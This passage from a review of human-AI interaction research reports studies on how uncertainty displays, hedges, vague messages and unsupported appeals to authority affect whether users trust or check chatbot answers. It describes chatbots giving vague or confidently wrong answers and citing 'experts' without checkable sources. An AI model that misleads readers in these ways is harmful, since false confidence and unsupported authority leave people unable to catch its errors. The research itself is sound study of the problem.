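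Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, extended the medical experiment by using numbers and graphics instead of verbal hedges. They showed 192 participants answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were correct. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw darker shading on more uncertain words. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

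None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 61.7% and 64.8% with them and 65.7% without. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each step made people less likely to open a link (31.8%, down from 55.7%) or search the web (24.7%, down from 34.2%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step scores let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. An open signal can thus discourage readers from checking an answer if it makes checking seem unnecessary. The displays also reflected the model's own estimates, which are often overconfident.

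Evidence from ordinary conversations is weaker but covers far more people. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. Both reactions were generally more common after an answer that expressed uncertainty, with a slight tilt towards asking for support. This association doesn't show that hedging caused the reactions, because chatbots may hedge more on questions where people would query the answer anyway. The records also don't show whether users looked for information elsewhere.

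Biswas and Lin found a related problem, though they did not measure vagueness. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, while only 1.3% contained a written web address. Phrases such as "experts say" can make an answer sound well supported without giving the reader anything to check.

### Comparing vague messages with hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 chooses it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see the model's choice and has to rely on its message. These messages were often vague, and sometimes just repeated the person's ambiguous description.

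The researchers showed recordings of the task to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move or step in. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Different groups saw different versions of the messages:

| Message | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5 | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Precise description added | 85.7 | 57.1% | 78.6% |
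| Precise, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 58.5 | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| Precise, with hedges where the model reported high uncertainty | 56.6 | 50.2% | 60.1% |

The original messages sounded just as confident as the precise ones, and people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Unlike Grice's traveller, they didn't take the vague wording as a sign that the AI might be unsure. This may be partly because repeating an instruction is a normal way to confirm it in that setting.

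Precise descriptions helped because they let readers notice mistakes. Someone who asks for a pink piece and reads that the AI has placed a blue one can see the error. A specific false statement can therefore be less harmful than a vague one if the reader has something to compare it with. Someone who asks where Leslie Ash was born usually has nothing to compare the answer with, so they would not notice the error in "Edmonton" in the same way.

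Hedges helped further, but the researchers had placed them using the correct answers, which a real system would not have. When they used the model's own reported uncertainty instead, they hedged some correct moves, and people accepted only 49% of those moves, compared with 87% without the hedge. That comparison covers only 13 moves. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good.

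No study described here compares an answer that hedges about a missing fact with one that leaves out the same fact without saying so. Poelitz and colleagues added hedges only to precise messages. Do and Geyer compared blurring with highlighting, but the highlighted text still contained the false claims. To test this directly, researchers could give readers one of three answers about Mark Bils: "1958", "1958, but I don't know the exact date" or a full date with "I think". They could then ask readers how much they believe the model knows and record whether they look for another source.

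For now, the evidence that vague wording fails to warn readers is stronger than the evidence that it wins their trust.

### When the missing detail matters

Whether a coarse answer is good enough depends on the reader's decision, as with Mark Bils's birth year and the voting age. In the UK, copyright in a novel normally lasts until the end of the 70th year after the author's death. Suppose a publisher wants to reprint a novel in December 2026 and asks a chatbot when the author died. "In the 1930s" is enough, because the copyright ended in 2009 at the latest. If the chatbot says "in the 1950s", the publisher needs a more precise answer, because the novel is free to reprint if the author died in 1955 but not if they died in 1956.

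The publisher knows the rule, so they can see that the second answer leaves the question open. A reader who doesn't know which detail matters is easier to mislead. Suppose someone with high blood pressure asks about painkillers and reads that common ones are "generally safe if you follow the instructions". Some of them, including ibuprofen, can raise blood pressure. A reader who doesn't know that painkillers differ in this way would find no reason in the answer to ask a follow-up question.

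Do and Geyer recognise this limit. They write that health decisions may need high precision, with little or no blurring. They also suggest letting readers hover over an answer to see the hidden text, which would at least tell them the system had changed something.

### What the experiments leave out

The experiments typically took half an hour or less. Even *Learning to Trust* (2026), which studies how people learn from experience to interpret an AI's confidence scores, took participants a median of about nine minutes. Over months of use, people might catch a chatbot inventing dates and become more careful. They would probably learn less from vague answers, which seldom turn out to be plainly wrong.

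The participants were also unlikely to notice missing details. Do and Geyer deliberately chose obscure people as the subjects of the biographies, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job. Do and Geyer suggest that readers who knew important information was missing might have rated the answers lower. Experts may still misread hedges. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians often struggle to interpret estimates of risk.

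Every experiment also used questions with a known right answer, so the researchers could count mistakes. Advice about a difficult colleague has no such answer, and someone who receives a generic reply may never find out what a better one would have included. To study this, researchers could ask readers what they think the advice leaves out, show them a more specific reply to the same problem, and then ask again.
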